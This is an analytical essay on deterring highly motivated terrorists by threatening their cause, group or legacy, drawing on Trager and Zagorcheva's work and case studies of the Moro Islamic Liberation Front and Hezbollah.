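# Deterring fanatics by threatening their cause, their group and their legacy

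## What deterrence requires, and why fanatics seem beyond it

Deterrence means stopping someone from acting by making them expect to be worse off if they act than if they don't. The threat is usually to life, liberty or property. Criminal courts threaten thieves with prison, for example, and the nuclear powers of the Cold War threatened each other's cities. But some people accept death or prison for the sake of something else. Value-based deterrence is the attempt to deter them by threatening what they value more than life, liberty or property, such as the success of their cause, the survival of their group, their holy places, their reputation or how later generations will remember them. The literature on the subject grew up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and deals mostly with terrorism. The same problem arises with anyone who values a goal above their own safety, including any AI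 developer who wants AI to replace humanity.

### Threat and offer

A state can deter by punishment, threatening to harm something the other side values if it acts, or by denial, making the act look unlikely to succeed. Bowen's *Deterring Mass-Casualty Terrorism* (2002) pointed out that the United States combined the two against hostile regimes with unconventional weapons, using missile defences for denial and the prospect of retaliation for punishment. Both differ from compellence, which means forcing someone to change what they are already doing. Bowen's example is the American bombing of Libya in 1986, which aimed in part to make Colonel Qaddafi stop sponsoring attacks in Europe. Deterrence is easier on the other side's pride than compellence. The National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002) noted that neither the Soviet Union nor NATO ever had to admit to hostile plans that it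 was afraid to carry out.

Trager and Zagorcheva, two political scientists who argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005/06) that states can deter many terrorists, define a deterrence strategy as a threat combined with an offer: the adversary must expect something better if it refrains. In their Cold War example, adding nuclear weapons does not weaken a state's threat, but it gives the state more to gain from striking first, so its promise to leave a restrained opponent alone becomes harder to believe. The opponent, now expecting an attack in any case, has a stronger reason to strike first itself.

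Deterrence therefore requires credibility and assurance. Credibility is how far the target believes that the deterrer would carry out the threat. Assurance is the promise, stated or implied, that the harm will not come if the target holds back. On Trager and Zagorcheva's account, a credible deterrer needs a reason to follow through as well as weapons, which means that punishing must not leave it worse off over the long run than letting the provocation pass. Mortal enemies can meet these conditions without any goodwill between them, so long as each expects the other to do what it has said.

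Punishment, then, works only when several things are true at once:

- The target understands the threat and knows which act would trigger it.
- Costs and benefits weigh enough in the target's decisions for a threat to make a difference.
- The deterrer can hold something of value at risk: it is visibly able to damage the thing, and it makes the damage depend on what the owner does.
- The target values that thing more than what it expects to gain by acting.
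- The target believes both the threat and the promise.

A little algebra ties the conditions together. Let *B* be what success is worth to the target and *p* the chance of success. Let *H* be the loss the deterrer threatens, *q* the chance (in the target's eyes) of suffering it after acting, and *r* the chance of suffering it after holding back. Acting is worth *pB − qH* and holding back is worth *−rH*, so restraint is the better choice when

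(*q − r*) × *H* > *p* × *B*.

Credibility raises *q*, assurance lowers *r*, and denial lowers *p*. If the target expects the same loss whatever it does, *q* equals *r*, the left side is zero, and even the most severe threat has no effect.

### The three objections

After September 2001 the American government doubted that terrorists could meet these conditions. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's National Security Strategy of 2002, stated that "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". It argued that this enemy favored wanton destruction, that its soldiers sought martyrdom, and that having no state protected it. Four years later, the White House's *Strengthen Alliances to Defeat Global Terrorism and Work to Prevent Attacks* summarized that strategy more mildly, stating that the country could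 "no longer simply rely on deterrence".

Trager and Zagorcheva found three arguments behind this kind of scepticism: that terrorists are irrational, that they want their ends too badly for any punishment to outweigh them, and that they have no fixed location where a state could retaliate.

Irrationality is the weakest reason for thinking fanatics cannot be deterred. Deterrence can work on adversaries who are not perfectly rational, as long as the prospect of losses has some influence on their choices. Terrorist groups commonly rank their goals and choose tactics to suit them. According to Robert Pape's research, groups took up even suicide bombing because it had worked against liberal democracies. Outsiders may also mistake unfamiliar priorities for madness. Bowen advised finding out how a particular group assesses losses, whether it cares more about avoiding them or making gains, and how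 far survival, recognition or power motivates it.

The difficulty of locating militants is a real practical problem, especially for threats against individuals. But groups have hosts, which are easier to locate. The National Academies panel thought that the Taliban might have discouraged an attack on the United States if they had believed they would lose power in Afghanistan as a result. A state can also affect whether a movement gets the territory or government it wants without knowing where its members are.

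That leaves motivation, which Trager and Zagorcheva call the most serious difficulty of the three. The inequality shows why. Suppose a man values the success of his cause a thousand times as much as his own freedom. An attack with one chance in a hundred of bringing that success is then worth ten times his freedom to him, and even certain imprisonment will not stop him. Denial is also difficult, because guards and barriers would have to push his chances below one in a thousand before the threat of prison could deter him. Harsher sentences soon reach a limit, because the state can threaten him with nothing worse than death, which he has already accepted. Trager and Zagorcheva quote Pape's conclusion that people willing to die are not deterred "by fear of punishment or of anything else".

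The words "or of anything else" do not follow, because someone who will die for a cause ranks something above his life and would hate to lose it even more. The objection depends on the assumption that *H* can consist only of life, liberty and property. If the state can instead hold the cause itself at risk, *H* and *B* both depend on how much he values the cause, and greater devotion increases both sides of the inequality. Suppose the same man has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of success, but believes that the attack would make his cause's ruin five percentage points more likely. If that ruin would be as large a loss to him as success would be a gain, he has reason to hold back however devoted he is. Trager and Zagorcheva's own reply to the objection is essentially the same. Whether any state can make such a threat and have a fanatic believe it is a separate, empirical question.

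"Fanatic" needs a definition that does not settle that matter in advance. Bowen associated fanaticism with unrealisable goals, disregard for common political and moral norms, and imperviousness to negotiation and inducement. On that usage no threat could move a fanatic, because the word already rules it out. Trager and Zagorcheva's measure of motivation is more useful: the extent to which people value their political goals over other ends such as life, liberty, property and social standing. A fanatic, accordingly, is someone who ranks a cause so far above life, liberty and property that threats to those three do not change what he does. He may be perfectly sane, and he need not be religious or violent. (The anthropologist Scott Atran's "devoted actor", bound to a group and to values he will not trade for money or safety, is a close relative.)

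Trager and Zagorcheva's definition excludes social standing that comes directly from terrorist activity, which matters for the threats discussed later. A bomber may care little what his old neighbours think but a great deal about his reputation among his comrades.

### What else a state might hold at risk

The National Academies panel had to consider what terrorists value. It declined to list those values with a matching threat for each, which it thought would be irresponsible. Terrorists committed to secrecy have little interest in revealing what they value. Outsiders can infer something from their choice of targets and their public statements, but much of the inference is guesswork. Terrorists' values also shift as leaders, opportunities and hoped-for supporters change.

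The panel named many things that terrorists value. They value their own lives, except when they decide for themselves that salvation or the cause justifies suicide. They also value their families, comrades, organisations, weapons, money and way of life, as well as their vision of the future. This vision is the cause, the state of the world that a movement wants to bring about, as distinct from the movement itself. A movement may survive the defeat of its cause, or dissolve itself because it has won, so a threat to one is not automatically a threat to the other. The panel also drew attention to honour, shame and revenge among committed Muslim terrorists, who were its main subject.

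The most recent review of the field, Sin's *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), gives reputation a larger place. The paper was written for a Pentagon research programme and issued by the consultancy NSI. Sin lists popularity, legitimacy (social, political and religious), prestige, group cohesion, leadership and safe haven as things a state might target to influence violent groups. His example is an information campaign that turns the public against a group whose operations depend on public support.

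The list needs careful handling because Sin takes the term "high payoff target" from American military doctrine, where it means a target whose loss to the enemy significantly helps one's own side succeed. That definition measures usefulness to the attacker, while deterrence needs something that the owner prizes and can keep by holding back. Destroying a safe haven may cripple a group without deterring anyone. A smear campaign that goes ahead whatever the group does doesn't deter either, because in the terms of the inequality it imposes *H* with *q* equal to *r*. Sin himself warns against confusing defeating terrorists with deterring them.

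Groups do protect their reputations, though. Bowen observed that the Irish Republican Army and the Basque separatists of ETA restrained themselves to keep sympathy for their cause, but he saw no such restraint in al-Qaeda or in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The National Academies panel listed six audiences that terrorists try to influence: potential recruits, their own members, host societies, the media, enemy societies and world opinion. An act that pleases one audience may repel another, which is a weakness a state might exploit.

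Neither list includes holy places or symbols as things to threaten. Bowen came closest when he asked what Osama bin Laden's equivalent of the World Trade Center would be, but he doubted the whole approach. Law, politics and ethics make it hard for a democracy to threaten families or cherished symbols openly, and a target who knows this will doubt a threat made in secret. Such threats might also increase the danger by alienating the public from which terrorists draw support.

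The panel's discussion of the media bears on legacy, meaning what survives of a person's work and name after death. The panel cited Ehud Sprinzak's idea of the "megalomaniac hyperterrorist", a self-appointed figure who wants to write a new chapter in history with one catastrophic attack. Sprinzak's examples were bin Laden, Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo. Such a man has already accepted his own death, but he presumably still wants to be remembered.

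The panel judged that direct threats to terrorists are of limited use compared with threats in other wartime settings. A government often cannot specify in advance which attack it wants to deter. A group may disbelieve the warning, take it as a provocation, or decide that the gain outweighs the punishment. It may even welcome retaliation, which helps it pose as a victim and rally the undecided. A loose network may have no one in full command of the people the state is trying to restrain.

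### An evidence score of 1

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed the literature on influencing violent extremist groups as part of a Pentagon project. Within ten weeks in 2011, the team gathered more than 300 hypotheses from across the social sciences, cut them to 183 and wrote a short literature review for each theme, according to START's *About the Project*. Hypothesis 173 is that threatening what terrorists and their supporters hold dear can be effective if the state understands what people at different levels of the network value. START's *Threatening what the terrorists and their supporters hold dear* (2012) gave this hypothesis an empirical support score of 1.

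The scale, which Helfstein and Canna (2011), in *Towards a Framework for Dealing with Potential Unintended Consequences of Influence Activities*, set out in full, runs from −1 to 9:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −1 | Clear findings against the hypothesis |
| 0 | No evidence either way |
| 1 | Anecdotal support only |
| 2–3 | Several studies with mixed results, mostly negative (2) or mostly positive (3) |
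| 4–6 | Support from one case study, several, or comparative case studies |
| 7–9 | Support from quantitative work, alone (7 and 8) or together with qualitative work (9) |

The scores measure the amount and kind of research, not the probability that a claim is true. A hypothesis that most studies contradict scores 2, higher than one supported only by a few encouraging stories. A score of 1 therefore means that nobody had tested the claim properly. Many other hypotheses also lacked clear support. START's *Descriptives* counts 50 of the 183 hypotheses with no relevant evidence and another 57 with contradictory findings.

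The examples behind the score support value-based deterrence less than the wording of the hypothesis suggests. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reported that British laws passed in 2006 against glorifying terrorism had deterred some radical clerics from preaching incendiary sermons. But a criminal law threatens ordinary punishment, so if the laws worked, it was because these clerics were not fanatics in the sense defined above. They belonged to the less committed part of a network, where traditional deterrence can still work. START's other two examples concern states. One is Iran, which reduced its support for terrorism in the 1990s because it feared American pressure, and the other is a study of how Washington misread Soviet thinking about nuclear war. None of the three examples involves a person who was ready to die but held back because someone had threatened his cause, his shrine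 or his name.

The need for assurance, an offer that gives the adversary a reason to hold back, has far firmer backing than the idea of threatening what fanatics love. Hypothesis 176, that deterrence backfires if the adversary sees no benefit in restraint, is one of the six that START rated highest for both evidence and relevance to extremist groups.

Part of the trouble is that successful deterrence is hard to measure. Bowen noted that a failure is plain to see, but when an attack does not happen, nobody can prove that the threat was the reason. No later review appears to have graded the claim again. Sin's 2024 paper surveys two decades of theories and models but assigns no evidence scores. It cites a 2023 study by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues which, according to its title, found that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. This finding concerns ordinary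 punishment, and it suggests that many terrorists are less indifferent to prison than the strategists of 2002 supposed.

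## Threatening the success of the cause

Arrests and convictions may deter many terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva proposed deterring fanatics by threatening their cause. The state warns a group that its political goals will become harder to reach if it attacks or helps others attack, and promises not to interfere with those goals if the group does neither.

### Why a cause can serve as a hostage

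The argument has three premises, and the threat fails if any of them is false.

Committed groups must rank their goals. Many organisations that speak of a global struggle care more about a local one, and some help foreign militants mainly to get money or skills to use at home. In 2001 the Colombian authorities arrested three members of the Irish Republican Army, whom they suspected of teaching urban bombing to the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army. The IRA had presumably not adopted the FARC's cause, so Trager and Zagorcheva infer that the two organisations had made a trade. They judge that the vast majority of the 42 groups then on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations were, to varying degrees, concerned mostly with local conflicts. Such a group can give up its foreign dealings to protect its goals at home.

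The state must also be able to make a group's goals harder to achieve without finding every member. Arrests and counterinsurgency require finding people, but other methods don't. A state can send money and arms to the government that the group is fighting, press that government to make no concessions, support the group's rivals, or restrict its travel and fundraising. Even a military campaign that fails to destroy a group may set its cause back by years. Trager and Zagorcheva add that the threat of force is most useful when force is only moderately effective, because the state can then harm the group but can't destroy it so easily that it has no need to bargain.

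Lastly, the two sides must not want exactly opposite things. Shining Path in Peru and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka may have been in zero-sum conflicts with their own governments, but not with the United States. Each might have gained something from working with al-Qaida, but would have lost far more if Washington had responded by backing the local government. Washington preferred not to spend its resources on them. Both sides could therefore do better with a tacit bargain in which the group kept away from al-Qaida and the United States kept out of the local war.

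A concession helps with deterrence only if the state can take it back. Trager and Zagorcheva use the release of captured militants as a counterexample. Releasing them strengthens the group but gives the state no later leverage over it, because highly motivated militants are by definition not afraid of being captured again. By contrast, a group can lose autonomy, a seat at negotiations or a foreign power's neutrality if it misbehaves.

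### Motivation and overlap

Trager and Zagorcheva sort groups by how strongly they are motivated and by whether the deterring state could accommodate any of their goals. Both are matters of degree, but a simplified grid has four cells:

| | The state could accommodate some goals | The two sides want exactly opposite things |
|---|---|---|
| Lower motivation | Threaten life, liberty and property | Threaten life, liberty and property |
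| High motivation | Threaten the political goals, and offer to leave them alone | No lasting deterrence by punishment, at best a temporary lull |

A single network usually contains people from both rows. A large attack needs financiers, suppliers and hosts as well as bombers, and a financier often has property and a comfortable life to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening these people, and punishing early steps towards an attack rather than waiting for the attack itself. The September 2001 plot took about five years of recruitment, visas, fundraising and flying lessons. Someone who would gladly die in an attack that was sure to succeed may be unwilling to risk prison for a plan that may fail.

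They think deterrence by punishment is impossible only in the bottom right cell. Threats to life and property fail there, as they do throughout that row, because the group is highly motivated. Threats to the cause also fail, because the group's aims and the state's are exactly opposed. Every setback to the group is then a gain for the state, so the state will inflict as many as it can, whether or not the group behaves. The group knows this, so it has nothing to gain by holding back. Denial may still work, because guards and barriers lower the group's chance of success without requiring it to trust anyone.

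Few groups belong in that cell. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that, for the United States, only certain parts of the al-Qaida network did. Even bitter enemies may share an interest in limiting how they fight. In 1996, for example, Israel and Hezbollah agreed to spare certain civilian targets.

A weakness of the grid is that an analyst can use it to explain away any failure. If a group attacks despite a threat to its cause, the analyst can always say afterwards that the group's preferences must have been exactly opposed to the state's. To be useful in advance, the classification has to depend on other evidence, such as what the group has traded away in the past or which foreign allies it has refused to help.

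### When restraint pays

Trager and Zagorcheva make their case mostly in words, but some invented numbers make it easier to check. Take a group that cares only about its cause. If it holds back, the cause has a 20% chance of success. An attack that the state leaves unanswered raises the chance to 25%, and an attack that the state answers lowers it to 10%. Let *q* again be the chance, in the group's eyes, that the state will carry out its threat after an attack. The cause's chance of success if the group attacks, in per cent, is then

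25(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 25 − 15*q*.

The group does better by holding back when 25 − 15*q* is below 20, which means when *q* is greater than 1/3.

This result does not depend on how much the group values its cause. If success is worth *V*, restraint is worth 0.20*V* and attacking is worth (0.25 − 0.15*q*)*V*, so *V* cancels out when the two are compared. *V* would not cancel out under a threat of prison, which is why that kind of threat fails against more zealous groups.

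Trager and Zagorcheva go further, arguing that high motivation increases the state's leverage because devoted people hate to run even small risks with their cause. This is only partly right, because devotion increases what the group stands to gain as well as what it stands to lose. Devotion adds to the state's leverage only when the group is tempted by something other than the cause, such as money. For example, a group offered a large fee to shelter foreign militants will refuse if it cares enough about the resulting damage to its own struggle.

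The threshold of 1/3 depends on how much the group hopes to gain from attacking and how much it has to lose. Suppose the state opens negotiations that raise the cause's chance under restraint from 20% to 24%. An unanswered attack would then add only one percentage point, and the group will hold back if it thinks the chance of an answer exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. But if the cause is nearly hopeless, the state has little to take away. With a 2% chance under restraint, 7% after an unanswered attack and 1% after an answered one, the group will hold back only if *q* exceeds 5/6, so a state that wants to threaten a cause may first have to give it some prospect of success.

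So far the group has trusted the state to leave it alone in return for restraint. Now suppose that the state may crush the cause anyway, with probability *r*, and so reduce its chance to 10%. Restraint then gives a chance of 20 − 10*r* per cent, and the group holds back only when

*q* > 1/3 + 2*r*/3.

If the group thinks there is a 50% chance that the state will break its promise, *q* must exceed 2/3. If it is sure the state will break it (*r* = 1), *q* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A group is in this position if its interests are exactly opposed to the state's, or if it wrongly believes they are.

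All of these percentages are the group's beliefs, which the state can influence only indirectly. (A group certain of victory would put its chance at 100% whatever the state did.) The state's reputation affects these beliefs a good deal. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 2,400 terrorist incidents against Americans between 1983 and 1998, to which the United States responded with military force only three times. Many of the incidents were presumably minor, and Washington did pursue the individuals responsible for larger ones. But bin Laden may have concluded from this record, and from the American withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia, that the United States was unwilling to make the sacrifices a serious response would require.

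### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The main test of the theory comes from the southern Philippines, where Muslims known as Moros have a long history of resistance to rule from Manila. In 1977 Hashim Salamat tried and failed to take over the leadership of the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF). Several thousand fighters stayed loyal to him, and in 1984 his faction took the name Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF). The MNLF made peace with the government in 1996 in exchange for a promise of greater autonomy. Within a month the MILF and the army were fighting. In 2000 President Joseph Estrada ordered an all-out offensive, and the army overran the MILF's main base, Camp Abubakar. The MILF fought on, which Trager and Zagorcheva take as evidence that it was highly motivated.

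The MILF had also helped more dangerous organisations. Western and Asian intelligence sources told the *New York Times* that it had opened Camp Abubakar to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request. A member of Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian network linked to the Bali bombing of 2002, had taught bomb-making at an MILF camp. Yet the MILF did not share these organisations' global aims. It condemned the attacks of September 2001 and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States. Its main goal was greater autonomy for Moros. Manila seemed willing to grant some, and the United States had little stake in the matter. On the grid, the MILF was therefore a highly motivated group whose goals the deterring states could partly accommodate.

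After September 2001 the two governments threatened to have the MILF put on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. Joint American and Philippine operations against a smaller group, Abu Sayyaf, also made it plain what might happen to the MILF. The events on record, as Trager and Zagorcheva report them, are as follows:

| Date | Event |
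|---|---|
| January–July 2002 | American and Philippine forces carry out Operation Balikatan against Abu Sayyaf |
| May 2002 | The MILF and Manila agree to form an Ad Hoc Joint Action Group against criminal gangs in MILF areas |
| June 2002 | The MILF warns Abu Sayyaf members to keep out of its territory |
| November 2002 | After talks with both governments, the MILF promises to help arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah operatives |
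| May 2003 | The American ambassador, Francis Ricciardone, warns that the MILF will be seen as terrorist if it continues acts of terrorism |
| October 2003 | Ricciardone warns that the MILF's area will lose $30 million in American aid unless the group cuts its links with Jemaah Islamiah |
| December 2004 | The two sides agree on working rules for the Joint Action Group |

By 2004 the MILF had gone beyond promising cooperation and was giving the army intelligence and operational support in strikes against Abu Sayyaf and the Pentagon Gang, a kidnapping group that had broken away from the MILF. Some of the intelligence was about former MILF members, and some operations took place in an MILF stronghold.

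Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the results of force against Abu Sayyaf. In Operation Balikatan, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers set out to neutralise the group and free three hostages. They killed several hundred members, but most of the leadership survived. One American hostage lived, but the other two hostages, an American and a Filipina nurse, died. The army pacified the island of Basilan, but Abu Sayyaf moved to the island of Jolo and carried out a series of bombings, one of which killed an American soldier. The presence of foreign troops also caused widespread resentment.

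This comparison supports the conclusion that force can hurt a group badly without achieving what the state wanted. It doesn't show that a threat would have worked better against Abu Sayyaf. Trager and Zagorcheva describe that group as motivated mainly by ransom money, so it had much less of a cause to threaten. The two cases are also not independent. If the MILF cooperated partly because it had watched Operation Balikatan, the use of force against Abu Sayyaf made the threat to the MILF believable.

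### Did the threats cause the change?

The case avoids two common problems in deterrence research. When a group does nothing, it may never have wanted to act, but the MILF had worked with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah before and so presumably had reasons to do so again. The pressure on it also increased suddenly after events unrelated to its own conduct. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that the new environment after September 2001 caused a significant change in the MILF's position on the foreign networks. But sporadic peace talks had begun several years before the attacks, and they say one "can only speculate" about whether the threats explained the later progress in those talks.

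The chronology is also a problem for the stronger of these claims. The MILF made its promise about the 100 suspects in November 2002, six months before the ambassador's first warning and almost a year before the one about aid. There may well have been earlier threats. Trager and Zagorcheva assume that the two governments made some in private, and according to the headline of one newspaper report they cite, from the same week as the promise, the United States had wanted the MILF on its terror list. So a threat of listing probably already existed, but nobody outside the negotiations knows what the MILF's leaders had heard by then or how much it influenced them.

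Washington's October 2003 threat to withdraw aid unless the MILF cut its ties with Jemaah Islamiah also suggests that US officials did not believe the group had already done so, despite the promise. Trager and Zagorcheva do not report how many of the 100 suspects the MILF helped to catch. They note that Philippine officials had changed their account of the MILF's foreign links, apparently as Manila's political needs changed, which makes the public record a poor guide to what the group was doing.

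Other explanations fit the same facts. In 2000 the MILF had lost its main base, along with the camp it had opened to foreign fighters. It had entered a ceasefire with the government in November 2001 and had an obvious interest in looking like a respectable negotiating partner. Abu Sayyaf and the Pentagon Gang were armed rivals in or near its territory, and it may have welcomed the army's help against them. Several of these motives could be described as fear for the cause, but a group can protect its own prospects without responding to a threat, and the evidence that the MILF was responding to one is weaker.

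It is also debatable how far this was value-based deterrence. Aid money and access to foreign donations are material goods, of the kind that sanctions usually target. They affected the MILF's cause because the money would have gone to the people it claimed to represent, and because listing would have made a settlement harder to reach. The gravest threat to the cause, that American forces would join the war against the MILF, seems to have been left implicit. Finally, the United States made limited demands. It called on the MILF to stop its violence against civilians and to drop foreign partners whose goals it did not share, but did not ask it to give up its struggle or its weapons.

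The case shows that a highly motivated armed group will turn against former associates when doing so serves its main goal. It is uncertain whether threats caused this or only hastened it.

### The autonomy deal up to 2026

The MILF waited more than another decade for the settlement it wanted. In 2008 negotiators initialled an agreement on ancestral land, but on 4 August the Supreme Court barred the government from signing it, according to MindaNews' *GPH-MILF Peace Implementing Panels finally meet; MILF’s “temporary pause” lifted* (2026). The MILF thus learned that Manila's negotiators could be unable to deliver an offer they had made in good faith. The two sides signed the Comprehensive Agreement on the Bangsamoro in March 2014. The conflict that the agreement was meant to halt had killed more than 120,000 people and displaced about two million, according to The Straits Times' *Coalition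 likely in Philippines’ Muslim south with no clear winner in election*.

The new autonomous region was created in 2019, with the MILF's chairman, Murad Ebrahim, as interim chief minister. From then on, going back to war would have put at risk a government, a budget and a legal status that the movement's members had fought for over decades. New Mandala's *The Bangsamoro’s unfinished peace* (2026) reported that the ceasefire had held in practice and that poverty in the region had fallen from 60.4% in 2018 to 32.4% in 2023. In September 2026 the government and the MILF extended the Joint Action Group of 2002 for another year, according to Yeni Şafak's *Philippines, Moro Islamic Liberation Front reaffirm KL peace commitments after Bangsamoro elections* (2026). Cooperation against extremists has therefore outlasted the American threats that may have started it by more than two decades, probably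 because the MILF now has offices and institutions of its own to protect.

Autonomy did not pacify the militants who stayed outside the deal, and threatening the autonomous region would not deter them because they never wanted it. Fighters linked to Islamic State held Marawi City for five months in 2017. The International Crisis Group (2019) noted that supporters of the new region presented it as an "antidote to extremism", while groups sympathetic to Islamic State continued their violence. The Lowy Institute reported that one such faction ambushed and killed four soldiers in January 2026.

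The government's side of the bargain has also weakened. Under the agreement, the MILF was to disarm in phases while the government provided money, services and security. Philstar's *Completion of MILF decommissioning pushed to advance Bangsamoro peace, says SAP Lagdameo* (2026) gives the latest verified totals, from July 2024: 26,145 of 40,000 fighters and 4,625 of 7,200 weapons had been decommissioned. In July 2025 the MILF suspended the last phase, which covers about 14,000 fighters, until the government met its obligations, including disbanding private armies. These fighters let the MILF threaten the peace, and once they disarm it will have few ways to punish the government for breaking a promise.

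The MILF had some reason to doubt that Manila would keep its promises. In March 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replaced Murad as interim chief minister with Abdulraof Macacua, the head of the MILF's armed wing. The appointment split the movement into two camps, which Khaleej Times' *Hung parliament* (2026) described as loyal to Murad and Macacua respectively. New Mandala observed that people in the region increasingly saw autonomy that a president could rearrange by appointment as "autonomy in name only". In terms of the numerical example, Manila had raised *r* by interfering with what the MILF valued even though the ceasefire was holding. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that a few months later an independent monitoring team found trust between the government and the MILF at its lowest since 2014.

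Relations recovered somewhat in 2026. The MILF paused its part in the peace process in March because the government's panel had no full chairman, and returned in August after Manila appointed one. The region held its first parliamentary election on 14 September, with turnout above 84%. On 30 October the new parliament chose Macacua as chief minister over Murad by 51 votes to 27, according to Arab News' *In historic first, Philippines’ autonomous Muslim-majority region elects chief minister*. The agreement that would formally complete the peace process was still unsigned on 20 October, when Daily Tribune's *MILF peace deal awaits Marcos-Murad meeting* (2026) reported that Murad was waiting for a date to meet the president. New Mandala reported that senior leaders in both camps had warned of a return to armed struggle.

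The split also makes it harder to deter the movement by threatening its cause, because such a threat works on leaders who can commit their followers. If some commanders no longer obey Murad, and others do not recognise Macacua, a group of them might resume fighting even though the rest of the movement would suffer for it. Manila can therefore rely less on the MILF's restraint the more it divides the movement.

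### Imitation, delay and displacement

A government that accommodates one armed group may encourage others to demand the same. The Philippines gives some grounds for this worry. The MNLF made peace in 1996, but the MILF fought on and later won a new autonomous region that replaced the MNLF's. A third movement might conclude that it should keep fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge the risk and advise states to explain why they treat groups differently and to weigh the danger case by case.

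They also suggest how a state could deter several groups at once when it lacks the resources to punish them all. If it threatens two groups equally, they may realise that it could not punish both. If it threatens only one, the other is free to attack. It can instead promise to concentrate its resources on whichever group proves more dangerous, which gives each a reason to be less violent than its rival. This should restrain both, provided that each can judge what the other is likely to do. But neither group has to stop its violence to avoid being the more dangerous one, so both could remain fairly violent.

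A harder problem is that a group may stay quiet to prepare a worse attack. Trager and Zagorcheva call this temporary deterrence and expect it mainly from groups whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's. They suggest it may help explain why terrorists in the 1990s carried out fewer attacks but killed more people in each. The numerical example shows why the calm may end. Suppose a group uses a few quiet years to prepare an attack that would raise its chance of success to 40% if the state did not respond. With the other figures unchanged, the state now needs *q* to exceed 2/3 instead of 1/3, so a threat that used to be strong enough no longer is. Until it attacks, the group looks the same as one that the threat has permanently deterred.

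Trager and Zagorcheva think that few groups would wait very long, since every month of preparation raises the risk of discovery. A lull can even help the state, if it uses the time to find and break up the group. But a state known to treat every lull as an opportunity to strike can no longer assure groups that it will leave them alone if they hold back, so other groups will see less reason to do so.

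The remaining objection is that a state may damage a local cause so badly that its supporters turn to a larger one. Egypt nearly eliminated the threat from Islamic Jihad at home, and Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that this may be one reason its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, chose new targets and joined bin Laden. Punishment may also drive separate groups together. When Western governments labeled the New People's Army, a communist group in the Philippines, as terrorist and froze its foreign assets, the group announced that it would join forces with the MILF. The MILF, which had only been threatened with the same measure, moved closer to the government. Two cases prove little, but the difference is consistent with a sanction having most influence before the state imposes it.

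Carrying out the threat therefore uses up some of the state's leverage, because a group whose cause is already ruined has no reason to fear for it. To avoid this, a state could respond to an attack with a limited and reversible setback, such as suspending talks or freezing aid until the group returns to its side of the bargain. But a milder punishment has to be more certain. If an attack followed by punishment left the cause with a 15% chance of success instead of 10%, the group would hold back only if it thought punishment more likely than not.

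## Threatening the survival of the group and the people it fights for

Members of a group whose cause is ruined may still want the group to survive. They have comrades and ranks in it, and they would lose their salaries and their protection from enemies if it broke up. Peaceful organisations also outlive their purposes. Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now known as the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. When vaccines had all but eliminated the disease in the United States, the charity turned to birth defects instead of closing.

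Other members regard their group as a tool and would let it perish if that brought victory. A threat to destroy it deters them only to the extent that they think the cause depends on the group. If they expect other people to carry on the struggle, they have little reason to fear the group's destruction. Such a threat should therefore work best on people who value the organisation for its own sake or think the cause would die with it. Outsiders often can't tell which sort of person is making the decisions.

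### A group must be able to save itself

A threat to destroy a group deters it only while the group can still survive by holding back. A group that expects destruction anyway may as well use the weapons it has left. Governments find it hard to offer groups a way to survive, because they usually want their enemies gone. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (2008), a study for the Pentagon of ten conflicts between states and armed groups since the 1780s, found that states had seldom set out to deter. Most had tried to eliminate the group, and any deterrence was a by-product.

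The Irish war of independence is one of the study's better examples of pressure combined with a way out. By 1921 the British had captured large stocks of arms and infiltrated the Irish Republican Army (IRA) so thoroughly that its leaders were alarmed. London also offered limited self-rule, and the IRA accepted terms that fell short of full independence. But the danger to the organisation did not persuade all its members to settle. Some refused the compromise and fought on against the new Irish Free State, which crushed them.

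A movement that governs territory has more to lose than a clandestine cell with a few members and a safe house. It has ministries, tax revenue, police, patronage and a population that may blame it for a war, and it can't hide any of these. The National Institute for Public Policy concluded that deterrence was more likely to work against groups with central leadership, little outside support, territory that the state could reach, and aims that allowed some tactical retreat. A movement that governs usually has central leadership and territory, but its leaders may not care about governing and may value the territory chiefly as somewhere to prepare for war.

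### Hezbollah

Hezbollah, a Shia movement that emerged in Lebanon in the 1980s with Iranian support, has an armed force, a political party and a network of schools and hospitals. Much of its constituency, the wider public it claims to speak for and draws support from, lives within easy reach of Israeli aircraft.

In the early 1990s Israel and Hezbollah each answered attacks on their forces by striking civilians identified with the other side. In April 1996 Israel launched Operation Grapes of Wrath to "break Hezbollah", in the words of an Israeli general quoted by Trager and Zagorcheva. Israel's bombardment drove 400,000 people north, partly to make them put pressure on Hezbollah and the Lebanese government. Israeli shells killed 102 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound. Hezbollah kept firing rockets throughout the operation.

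The operation ended when the United States brokered an understanding. Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, while Israel and its Lebanese ally, the South Lebanon Army, agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Both sides could still fight over the strip of southern Lebanon that Israel occupied. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a group in this position limits its violence for fear of losing the ability to fight for its cause. Hezbollah could accept the limit because it could still pursue its main military aim, driving Israel out of the south. But the bombardment had also threatened its public support and its relations with the Lebanese government, so nobody can say how much of its restraint came from concern for its own survival.

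Hezbollah also deterred Israel. After Israel killed Hezbollah's secretary-general and struck one of its training camps, the group bombed the Israeli embassy and a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, Israel refrained from killing senior Hezbollah leaders from 1994 until 2006.

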